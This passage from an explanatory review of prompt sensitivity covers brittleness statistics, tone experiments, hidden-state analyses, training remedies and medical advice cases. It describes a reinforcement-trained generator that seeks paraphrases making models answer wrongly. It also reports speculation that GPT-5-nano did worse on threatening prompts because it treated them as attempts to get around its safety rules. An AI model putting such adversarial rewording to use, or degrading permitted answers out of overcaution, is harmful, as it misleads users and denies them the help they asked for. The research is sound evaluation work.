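Average accuracy can stay level while individual answers change, as Hua's data showed, so the Meta team also analysed the results question by question. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a share p of the answers is right, their variance is p(1 − p). This is zero when all the answers are right or all are wrong, and 0.25 when half are right. With one run per wording, the total variance has only two parts:

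total variance = variance between the questions' averages + average variance within a question

An invented example with four questions and four wordings shows how this works.

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
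| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.25. The average variance within a question is (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 4, or 0.125. The four question averages (1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0) also have a variance of 0.125, which accounts for the rest. The brittleness score is the share of the total variance that lies within questions, here 50 per cent. Every wording scores 50 per cent, so someone who compared only the four test scores would find no sensitivity to wording.

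*Brittlebench* puts this share, the brittleness score, at roughly half for most of the open-weight models. For the commercial models it is lower but still above a quarter. The score is easy to misread because it depends on the total variance. If a model answers 98 questions out of 100 correctly under every wording, and the other two correctly under half of the wordings, its score is also about 50 per cent, although only two questions are unstable. A harsher set of changes would raise the score too, so it is useful only for comparing models tested with the same changes.

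A more serious weakness is that the score includes sampling variation, because each model answered each version of a question only once. The four columns in the example could have come from running the same prompt four times, with the model guessing on questions B and C, and the score would still be 50 per cent.

The researchers assume that differences between runs are negligible. This is plausible for Claude at temperature zero, but they report no temperature for GPT-5. Some recent models vary a lot even when the prompt stays the same. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 285 short dilemmas, such as whether to get a dog or an e-book reader out of shallow water first. Each model received every prompt four times. GPT-5.6 Sol never switched between the two actions on 92.3 per cent of the prompts, but for DeepSeek V4 Pro the figure was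 only 64.9 per cent. These dilemmas have no correct answer, and models may be steadier on facts. Still, an experiment that treated the four runs as four wordings would have wrongly attributed DeepSeek's switches, on about a third of the prompts, to changes in wording.

### Whether written reasoning helps

A model that works through a question step by step might recover the meaning of a garbled sentence before it answers. The Meta team tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with the three most harmful word-level changes. Accuracy fell from 92.0 to 89.2 per cent without written reasoning, and from 93.0 to 90.6 per cent with it. Reasoning reduced the loss from 2.8 points to 2.4.

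Even that improvement mostly reflects a lower error rate on undamaged prompts. Damaging the prompts raised the error rate from 8.0 to 10.8 per cent without reasoning and from 7.0 to 9.4 per cent with it, an increase of about a third in both cases. GPT-5, acting as a judge, also rated the quality of the reasoning about two points lower on a scale of 100 when the prompts were damaged.

Claude's accuracy in this analysis is far above the 78.6 per cent in the main results, probably because the analysis pools all the questions, so larger benchmarks count for more, and because it leaves out replies from which the program could not extract an answer. Some of the losses in the main results may therefore be unreadable replies rather than wrong ones. Hua's team found a more serious form of this marking problem in older tests.

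### Searching for a paraphrase that fails

A model's average-case sensitivity is the chance that an ordinary rewording changes the outcome. Its worst-case sensitivity is the chance that at least one rewording in a set changes the outcome, and it grows with the size of the set. If each rewording independently has a 2 per cent chance of making a correct answer wrong, the chance that at least one will do so is about 10 per cent with five rewordings and about 64 per cent with fifty.

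Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, went further and trained a model to find harmful rewordings. Their paraphrase generator is a small Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning on about 7,000 factual questions that a second copy of the same model had answered correctly. In the first stage, the generator earned a reward for paraphrases that kept the meaning and differed from one another. In the second stage the reward worked as follows:

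- If a judge, DeepSeek-V3, decided that the meaning had changed, the reward was zero.
- If the second model still answered correctly, the reward was also zero.
- If the meaning was intact and the answer was wrong, the generator received its first-stage reward plus a bonus.

The researchers then tried the generator on other models. GPT-5 correctly answered 5,437 of the 9,910 questions in SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. It got 9.9 per cent of those 5,437 wrong after a single paraphrase, and 26 per cent wrong in at least one of five paraphrases. If every question had been equally likely to fail and the five attempts independent, it would have failed at least once on about 41 per cent. The same questions therefore tended to fail under more than one paraphrase.

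Neither figure estimates what happens when an ordinary user rewords a question. The generator was instructed to write in confusing styles, with double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language as suggestions. A mild invented example would be "Of the nation known as Australia, which city is it that serves as the capital?" The experiment also counted only answers that changed from right to wrong. The 9.9 per cent amounts to 5.4 per cent of the whole question set, and GPT-5 may have correctly answered paraphrases of some questions it originally got wrong.

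The training seems to have contributed less than the instructions. Yu and colleagues gave the same instructions to models without this training and compared the results on TruthfulQA, with a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters answering the questions. Single paraphrases from DeepSeek-V3 turned 50.8 per cent of the Qwen model's correct answers wrong, compared with 45.5 per cent for the trained generator. The untrained version of the generator reached 30.3 per cent, but only 65 per cent of its paraphrases kept their meaning, compared with 87 per cent after training. Dividing by those shares gives a failure rate per valid paraphrase of roughly 47 per cent before training and 52 per cent after, so training mainly taught the generator to preserve meaning. The study did not test plainly worded paraphrases, so it has no average-case figure to compare with its worst case.

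Errors in judging whether a paraphrase keeps a question's meaning matter more for strong models, because these models fail less often. Human annotators accepted 83 per cent of the single paraphrases in a sample of 100 TruthfulQA questions, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87 per cent of the full set. The sample is small, so the gap could be chance. But GPT-5 failed on only 6.2 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions it had answered correctly when they were reworded once, so a few paraphrases that changed the meaning could account for a good part of those failures.

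### When "I don't know" counts as an error

In OpenAI's 2022 example, a model said it did not know the answer until the user rephrased the question. Yu and colleagues start with questions that a model answers correctly, so their results would not include this case. If a correct answer turned into "I don't know", they could include it and would probably count it as a failure.

The judge's published instructions cover exact matches, partial matches and mismatches, but not replies that give no answer. On PopQA, another of the three question sets, the model's answer has to match the reference text exactly, so "I don't know" counts as wrong. The prompt also includes an instruction to output only a final answer, which may discourage such replies. The failures that the paper calls hallucinations may therefore include admissions of ignorance as well as false statements. A user who reads "I don't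 know" knows to try again, but may not notice that a confident answer is false.

### Rude and polite prompts

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, asked GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, from very polite to very rude, and ran each version ten times. Accuracy rose from 80.8 per cent for very polite prompts to 84.8 per cent for very rude ones, which began with remarks such as "Hey gofer, figure this out." That is a difference of two questions out of 50. Their statistical tests treated the ten runs as independent observations, so they can show that the gap is likely to recur on the same questions but provide little evidence about other questions.

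Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the experiment in February 2026 for a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*, and the gap did not recur. On the same 50 questions, GPT-4o scored 82.2 per cent with very polite prompts and 82.6 with very rude ones, and did worst with neutral ones. In November 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez still reported the original result in Fortune, under the title *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*.

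The longer paper also tested four models on 570 MMLU questions, in seven tones now including flattery and threats. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash varied by about two percentage points or less. GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, fell from 82.4 per cent with neutral prompts to 71.2 with threatening ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with threatening prompts. The researchers suggest that GPT-5-nano treated hostility as a possible attempt to get around its safety rules, but they call their account of the models' inner workings speculative.

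Kumar and Dobariya's next experiment, in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), gives little support to that explanation. They again used 570 MMLU questions and ten runs, but made the opening remarks similar in length and asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5-nano now scored 86.4 per cent with the neutral prompt and 86.9 with the threat. The new threat was milder than some of the earlier ones, and the reasoning may have helped, so the cause of the original drop remains unclear. By contrast, Dobariya and Kumar report that a study by other researchers, *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), found that neutral or friendly prompts generally did better than very rude ones on GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, though the differences were significant only in some humanities subjects.

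Length varied much more than accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used an average of 1,222 tokens per answer after the neutral prompt and 2,195 after the polite one. That is an increase of about 80 per cent, though the paper reports the difference as 44.3 per cent because it divides by the longer length. But the prompts differed in more than tone. The neutral one asked for "the single letter" of the correct option, the rude one told the model not to "give any extra text", and the polite one asked it to evaluate the question "carefully". At least part of the difference in length may therefore come from models following instructions about length.

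### A creative task for newer models

The models in these tone experiments are small or date from 2025 or earlier. *AlienBench* (November 2026) tests newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, though it scores novelty instead of correctness. Each model describes an alien creature ten times for a basic prompt and ten times for each of five rewordings. Depending on the wording, the average novelty score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra.

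The wording affected which model looked most original. Claude Opus 5.5 came first of four with the basic prompt, but third when the prompt said that the creature "evolved" on its planet or asked for one "found on an alien world". However, ten answers per wording are few for such an open task, and the rewordings are not perfect synonyms. The word "evolved", for example, may direct a model towards biology.

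## What happens inside a model when a prompt is reworded

Any rewording changes a model's calculations at least slightly, but often the answer stays the same. A change is more likely when the leading answers have similar probabilities. Suppose a model must answer A or B, and gives A a probability of 55 per cent and B 45 per cent. The log-odds of A, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, are log(55/45), or 0.20. If a new wording shifts the log-odds by 0.3 towards B, they fall to −0.10. The probabilities become 47.5 per cent for A and 52.5 per cent for B, so at temperature zero the answer changes from A to B.

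Now suppose the model had given A 95 per cent and B 5. The log-odds are 2.94, and the same shift lowers them to 2.64. A still has 93.4 per cent, so the model still answers A. A rewording would have to shift the log-odds almost ten times as far to change the answer.

It doesn't matter here whether the shift comes from a typing error, a synonym or a bias towards one label like those Zhao's team found in GPT-3. Close decisions would explain why Hua's team saw more unstable answers on graduate-level questions than on school science, and why GPT-5 tended to fail on the same questions under several of Yu's paraphrases. A long answer contains hundreds of such choices, so it has many more chances to change.

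### A bound on the change

To see where the shift comes from, researchers look at a model's hidden states. A transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using that vector and the ones at earlier positions. These intermediate vectors are the hidden states. After the last layer, the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the vector at the end of the prompt.

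Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat everything above a given layer as a function that takes a hidden state and returns the log-probability of a token y. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two wordings produce at that layer. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a straight-line approximation, gives

log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

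Here g is the gradient, a vector that gives the rate at which the log-probability changes with each number in h₀. The dot product on the right equals the length of g, times the distance between the hidden states, times the cosine of the angle between g and h₁ − h₀. A cosine is never greater than 1 or less than −1, so, as far as the approximation holds,

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

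where the double bars stand for length. If the right-hand side were close to zero, the two wordings would have to give the token almost the same probability.

Liu and Chu computed this bound for 11 open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests into 12 prompt templates and took the letter of the correct option as y. For Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, the distance between the hidden states grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising.

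They contrast this with ResNet, an image-recognition network, which they trained to sort pictures into ten classes. ResNet moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They argue that language models instead move prompts with the same meaning apart, so the models have to learn each wording separately and may learn some better than others.

The researchers also compared ways of altering a prompt and found that typing errors usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. They suggest this is because misspellings break up the usual tokens most, while paraphrases keep most of them. Moving the answering instructions to the front of the prompt had a larger effect than adding a word such as "carefully" to the end of those instructions. According to the paper's main text, such changes in token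 position matter more than replacing a word, but an appendix states the opposite. Some of the replacements were also not synonyms, such as "smart" or "friendly" for "helpful".

### Does the distance explain the sensitivity?

A high upper bound permits a large change in probability but doesn't show that one occurs. Suppose the gradient has a length of 0.05 and the hidden states are 70 apart. The bound is then 3.5, but if the gradient is perpendicular to the difference between the hidden states, the estimated change is zero. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, roughly the size of Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states, two random directions have a cosine of about 0.02, which would make the estimated change about 0.06. Real differences between prompts are not random, but the example shows that the estimated change can be far below the bound.

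The linear approximation is also doubtful. A straight line follows a curve closely only over short distances, and the paper doesn't show that a distance of 70 is short. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors. If those errors are large, the true change could exceed the bound.

The comparison with ResNet has a problem too. For the images, the researchers scaled every vector to length 1, so that only its direction counted. Two such vectors can be at most 2 apart, so the distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Hidden states in transformers generally get longer from layer to layer, because each layer adds to the vector it receives. The distance between two vectors would therefore grow even if the angle between them stayed the same.

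The direct measurements are more informative. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability that Qwen1.5-4B gave the correct letter differed by an average of 2.49 between two templates, which is a factor of about 12 in probability. However, the model's choice depends on how probable the letters are relative to each other, which doesn't change if they all become less probable by the same factor. That could easily happen here, because some templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, where the model may well start with a word instead of a letter. The paper reports changes of similar size for incorrect letters, as one would expect if the letters' probabilities rise and fall together. This could also explain why, in nine of the 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the correct letter's score than the question did.

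Liu and Chu also tested the role of the distance with activation steering. They ran the model on one wording, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from the other wording, which sets the distance at that layer to zero, and let the remaining layers continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the model, to 1.06 halfway through and to 0.73 at three quarters. They found the same pattern in all 11 models.

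They conclude that the distance between the two prompts' hidden states causes the sensitivity, but some of the reduction is built into the method. Copying in the other prompt's hidden state also copies whatever that state contributes to the answer, and doing so after the last layer would remove the whole difference by definition. The experiment does show how early the wording affects the end of the prompt. By halfway through the layers, replacing one hidden state removed more than half of the difference. To show that distance itself matters, the experiment would also have to move the hidden state equally far in other directions and compare the results.

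All 11 models have 4 billion parameters or fewer and were released in 2024 or earlier. Within each model family, the bound rose and fell with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, but each family has only two or three models.

### Prompts grouped by format

*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that measured similarity by the direction of the vectors, so their length could not distort it. Small models played text games, such as tidying a house, by choosing actions from a list. The prompt described the goal, the surroundings, the player's possessions and the possible actions. The researchers wrote it in four formats: a plain list, the same list in another order, a version with tags like those in a web page, and ordinary prose.

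Cosine similarity is 1 for hidden states that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two different situations in the same format had a similarity of about 0.99, compared with only 0.38 to 0.55, depending on the model, for the same situation in two formats. The models therefore grouped prompts much more by surface form than by meaning. Shared vocabulary can't be the whole reason, since two of the formats differed mainly in the order of the information.

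Hidden states with a similarity of 0.99 can still carry different content. After reinforcement learning on the first format, two of the models completed more than 90 per cent of the household games in that format, although the hidden states of different situations still had a similarity of at least 0.99. The information the models needed must have been in the small remaining differences. With another format, the success rate fell by as much as 30 percentage points.

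Aissi and colleagues then trained the models on all four formats. In the household games, success rates no longer differed significantly between formats, but the hidden states stayed as far apart as before. A model can therefore learn to act consistently across formats while its hidden states remain far apart, contrary to what Liu and Chu's explanation suggests.

Bringing the hidden states together did help models handle a new format. The researchers trained another set of models to play in the first format only, but added a contrastive loss, a penalty that pulls the hidden states of the same situation together and pushes those of different situations apart. These models succeeded in 76 to 92 per cent of games in a fifth format that no model had seen, compared with 66 to 80 per cent for models trained on four formats. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, and the games used a narrow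 range of language, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for a chatbot.

### Familiar and explicit wording

Some wordings may work better because the model has seen similar text more often. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) tested this on two open models, Meta's OPT and the multilingual Bloom. When the largest OPT model was asked to sort news articles by topic, its accuracy was 40.9 per cent with the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2 per cent with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

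The researchers couldn't simply count how often each prompt occurred in the training data, because only 9 of their 108 prompts for this task appeared there word for word. They used perplexity instead. As *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines it, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gives to the successive tokens of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Familiar text has a low perplexity.

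On the news task, the correlation between perplexity and OPT's accuracy was −0.77, so familiar prompts tended to score higher. The correlation was weaker or absent on other tasks, such as judging whether sentences were grammatical (−0.04) and film reviews (+0.14). Compared with handwritten prompts, the three prompts with the lowest perplexity raised average accuracy by 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom, but lowered Bloom's accuracy on the news task by 12.5 points.

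On average, OPT and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten most familiar prompts (those with the lowest perplexity), but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate. Familiarity therefore leaves much of a prompt's success unexplained, which fits FormatSpread's finding that a format that worked well for one model often did not for another. Gonen and colleagues also used log-likelihood scoring, so some of the gaps may come from the problems that Hua's team described.

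*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) looks for features that stable prompts share, using a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen-plus. The researchers collected its answers to 12,000 instructions, each in 11 versions, and had another model score the answers out of 100. Scores varied less between versions for instructions with high average scores. The researchers call this a scaling law, but scores near 100 have little room to vary. Some versions also added irrelevant background or vague terms such as "roughly", so not all versions kept the original meaning.

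Technical terms and explicit directions, such as "step-by-step explanation", were more common in instructions whose scores were high and varied little. Adding such language to programming prompts reduced the variation in scores by 40.7 per cent. Part of the gain probably comes from changing the request to something more specific, as when "Compare and contrast" replaces "Tell me about".

### Why no single wording is best

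If one wording were best for every question, developers could simply recommend it. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, measured how far this is from being true. Sadrieh trained four Llama and Qwen models on 48 collections of language tasks and tested them on 11 others, with 5 to 15 human-written templates for each test. The models ran at temperature zero. The thesis compares two gaps:

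interaction share = 1 − (gap between best and worst wording over the whole test) / (average gap between best and worst wording on a single question)

If a test has two questions and two wordings, and one wording gets both questions right while the other gets both wrong, the gap between wordings is the same for both questions and the interaction share is zero. If each wording gets a different question right, both wordings score 50 per cent on the test. Each question still has a gap of 1, but the gaps run in opposite directions, so the interaction share is 100 per cent.

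The average was 54 per cent. It was above 70 per cent on tests of whether one sentence follows from another and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every question, it was only 15 per cent. The figure is a ratio of gaps, not a share of variance, and it tends to rise with the number of templates. A high figure doesn't prove that every question has its own ideal wording, since the figure would also be high if each rewording tipped close decisions more or less at random.

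### Training on several wordings

The simplest remedy in training is to show the model each example in several wordings. Sadrieh compared this with training on one wording. The measure was the variance of a question's score across wordings, excluding questions that the model failed in every wording. On new questions from the training tasks, in wordings the model had seen, training on several wordings reduced the variance by 28 to 75 per cent. On new tasks, the variance fell by at most 23 per cent, and for one model it did not fall at all. Much of what the models learned was evidently specific to the tasks and wordings in their training.

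One possible obstacle is that different wordings of the same example call for conflicting changes to the model's parameters. In training, the gradient shows whether to raise or lower each parameter to make the correct answer more probable. Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each wording of the same examples in Llama-3.2-1B and found that, for 57 per cent of the parameters, at least two wordings gave opposite directions. Averaging the gradients, as standard training does, reduced their size by about a fifth.

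The 57 per cent is well below what chance would produce. With five wordings, about the average in the training data, random directions would disagree at least once on 94 per cent of parameters. The gradients mostly agreed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54. Conflicts were most common in the early layers, and Sadrieh suggests that later layers depend less on a prompt's exact wording.

To reduce the conflicts, Sadrieh adapted a method for merging separately trained models, called TIES. It works in three steps:

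1. For each wording, set the smallest 20 per cent of the gradient's entries to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the positive and the negative entries separately and choose the direction with the larger total.
3. Average only the entries that point in that direction.

If three wordings give a parameter gradients of +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, the ordinary average is +0.2. The merged gradient excludes the −0.2 and averages the other two, which gives +0.4.

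The table shows the results on the new tasks. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Model | Score, one wording | Score, many wordings | Score, merged gradients | Variance, one wording | Variance, many wordings | Variance, merged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.481 | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.149 | 0.114 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.521 | 0.548 | 0.541 | 0.133 | 0.124 | 0.056 |
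| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.638 | 0.658 | 0.643 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.034 |

Compared with mixing the wordings at random, merging reduced the variance by 41 per cent in the small Llama model and 55 per cent in the small Qwen model, but it also lowered the average score somewhat. The scores under the worst template barely changed. In the 8-billion-parameter models, most or all of the advantage disappeared. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and suspects that merging doesn't work well with it. Because model size and training method changed together, the results can't show which was responsible.

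The gain also depends on the scoring method. Under log-likelihood scoring, merging reduced the variance by only 8 per cent in the small Llama model and 2 per cent in the small Qwen model. Merging may therefore have affected how the models wrote their answers more than which answer they gave the highest probability. The thesis's significance tests resample the questions but not the training runs, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

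Sadrieh also tested two existing methods that add a penalty during training. One of them, PPCL, penalises differences between the probabilities a model gives under different wordings. It produced the lowest variance of any method in Llama-3.1-8B, but in both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single wording.

Like Aissi and colleagues' method, CoIN uses a contrastive loss, but it applies the loss to the hidden state at the end of the answer. This grouped examples by meaning at that position but had much less effect at the end of the prompt, where the model starts to answer. Sadrieh therefore moved the loss to the end of the prompt in the two small models. The hidden states there then grouped strongly by meaning, but the answers became no more consistent, and the Qwen model's average score fell by 4.4 points. At least in these models, grouping the hidden states of prompts by meaning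 was not enough to make the answers agree.

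## Medical and biological questions: how wording changes what an answer includes

Most of the experiments so far marked each answer right or wrong. Medical questions often need a finer measure, because a reply can be entirely true and still leave out a warning the patient needed. Rewording can also change the advice in cases where doctors might disagree.

### Measuring what an answer includes

An answer's completeness is the share of the necessary points that it includes. Suppose a doctor lists eight things a patient should know about a new drug. A reply that covers six of them is 75 per cent complete. If the question is reworded and the new reply covers only four, it is 50 per cent complete, even if nothing in it is false. *RubricsTree* (2026) marks health answers with this kind of checklist. A model judge checks for anything a human doctor would have flagged, then scores each criterion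 1 or 0.

Simply counting omissions gives a missing emergency sign the same weight as a missing detail about storage. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) includes a five-point scale that grades omissions by the harm they could cause. A reply gets the lowest score if it leaves out emergency signs or a life-threatening reason to avoid a treatment, and the next lowest if it lacks instructions such as how often to take a dose. *HealMed* (2026) also uses a five-point scale, on which a reply can get full marks without including every inessential detail in the expert-checked reference answer. These scales require more judgment than a checklist, and Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording a judge's instructions affected five-point ratings most.

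For answers that are lists, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items in both lists by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of 20 items that share 10 contain 30 different items, so their Jaccard index is 10/30, or 0.33, even though half of each list is the same. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared items by the length of the shorter list, which gives 10/20, or 0.5. Unlike completeness, the Jaccard index falls when a list includes extra items. If 35 items belong on a list and an answer gives all 35 plus 92 others, it is 100 per cent complete, but its Jaccard index with the correct list is 35/127, or 0.28.

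### Two descriptions of a headache

Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute led a randomised trial of chatbots as medical advisers, which Nature Medicine published in February 2026. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), nearly 1,300 online participants read medical scenarios written by doctors and decided what might be wrong and what to do. One group used a chatbot, and a control group used other sources, such as web searches.

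*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, describes a study in which chatbot users did no better than the control group. The chatbot users chose the right course of action less than half the time and identified the right condition about 34 per cent of the time. When the researchers typed in the full scenarios themselves, the chatbots identified the condition 94 per cent of the time.

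Two participants who started with the same information got opposite advice from GPT-4o. One described a "terrible headache", a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended painkillers and rest in a dark room. The other wrote "I have suddenly developed the worst headache ever", also mentioned the stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this user to go to the emergency room because the symptoms could indicate meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

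Bean commented that "very, very small words make very big differences", but the word "suddenly" justified some of the change in advice, because a sudden, severe headache is a warning sign of bleeding in the brain. Yet GPT-4o also cited the stiff neck and sensitivity to light as reasons for alarm, and both users had reported those symptoms. Only one user asked what to do, which may have encouraged more direct advice. Some of the difference could also be sampling variation, because each message received only one reply.

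Apart from chance, differently worded messages can produce different advice for three reasons. One user may leave out a fact that another includes. The wording may signal what kind of answer the user wants or expects. The model may also react to a difference that should not matter, which is prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. The Oxford trial cannot separate these causes because its participants' messages differed in several ways at once.

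### When users leave out facts

The Star reports that about half of the mistakes in the trial appeared to come from participants giving the chatbot too little information. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains that lasted an hour but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The missing details would probably have pointed to gallstones.

In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on medical exam questions with one kind of information removed at a time. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, accuracy fell most without the results of physical examinations and laboratory tests. On Medbullets, which has more complex cases, accuracy fell most without the patient's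 account of the symptoms and their onset, which is also the part that a patient at home can supply.

If a user leaves out a relevant fact, rewording the question won't supply it, but the chatbot can ask for it. OpenAI told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version.

It is hard to change the wording of a medical case without also changing its facts. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, had a language model rewrite 60 structured case descriptions the way a patient might put them, with instructions not to add or remove anything. A physician compared each rewrite with its source and rejected eight, or 13 per cent. Four had softened signs of urgency, and two had weakened the link in time between symptoms and test results.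 Without such a check, researchers can easily mistake the effect of changed facts for an effect of wording.

### Questions that suggest an answer

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, kept the evidence fixed and changed which answer the question's wording seemed to suggest. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials of a treatment, then asked about it in a positive or negative form, such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" A model judge recorded which conclusion each answer said the evidence supported.

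Answers to the positive and negative forms of a question agreed 72.0 per cent of the time, while two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore occurred without any change in wording. The framing added about 4 percentage points of disagreement, and nearly 8 in conversations where the user pressed the same view for four turns.

Some of the paired questions could reasonably have different answers. One pair asks whether studies show that a treatment is good or harmful for a condition, and another reports that a friend had good or bad results. However, the pair most affected by wording was "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?", even though the same trials should answer both questions. The researchers did not ask the negative questions twice, so part of the 4 points could be because models answer negative questions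 less consistently. Agreement was about the same for technical terms and plain ones, such as "uterine carcinosarcoma" and "womb cancer".

Other people's opinions can have a similar influence. Lim and colleagues added a false opinion to each question, either that other physicians had "ruled out" the correct answer or that they thought it "might not be" correct. The confident version caused more errors, and GPT-4o was the most susceptible model. The case descriptions still supported the correct answers, although a model may reasonably give some weight to a confident physician.

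### Ranking the same genes under two instructions

In one biological experiment, a seemingly small change in wording changed the task itself. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of genes from lung cancer patients. For each gene, it listed how much the gene's activity differed between tumour and lymph node samples (the effect size) and an adjusted p-value, which is lower when the statistical evidence for a difference is stronger. The models had to pick the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes.

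One prompt told them to use both the effect size and the statistical evidence. The other told them to rank primarily by effect size and use the p-values only to break ties or near-ties. Each model received each prompt ten times at temperature zero, and its lists were nearly identical from run to run. Between the two prompts, the results were very different:

| Model | Genes on both lists | Jaccard index |
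|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17 of 20 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 | 3 of 20 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |

Two random selections of 20 genes from 127 would share about three on average (20 × 20 / 127), so Gemini's lists overlapped no more than they would by chance. Sampling variation cannot explain the low overlap, since each prompt gave stable lists. But the prompts set different ranking rules, and a simple sorting program that followed them would probably also have produced different lists. Riasat calls the prompts semantically equivalent, but also acknowledges that they prioritize different objectives.

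Gemini may simply have followed the new rule. In an almost identical task that asked for both criteria, its list exactly matched the reference list, which ranks genes by p-value alone. So it may have ignored effect size until a prompt put effect size first. The experiment could show prompt sensitivity only if it used two prompts that state the same rule in different words.

Claude's perfect score is more worrying, because it returned the same genes under both rules. In three related tasks, its answers did not overlap with the reference at all, and in another, none of the 20 gene names it gave in each run appeared in the table. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a stable answer can be wrong than that wording alone changes answers.

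### The same facts in a different style

Extra spaces and typing errors carry no medical information, so they provide a cleaner test. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed patients' messages in nine ways and tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Simple programs inserted errors and spaces or changed the capitals and punctuation. The smaller Llama model rewrote messages in uncertain or colourful language and changed or removed references to gender. The spaces and typing errors imitated the writing of patients with limited English or little technical skill, and the uncertain language imitated that of patients with health anxiety, according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*.

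The models answered each message three times. The smaller Llama model then recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinic, or have a laboratory test or something similar. To allow for sampling variation, the researchers subtracted the changes they saw when the models answered the original message again. The table shows the remaining effect on advice to manage at home, in percentage points.

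| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Average reported for all nine | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

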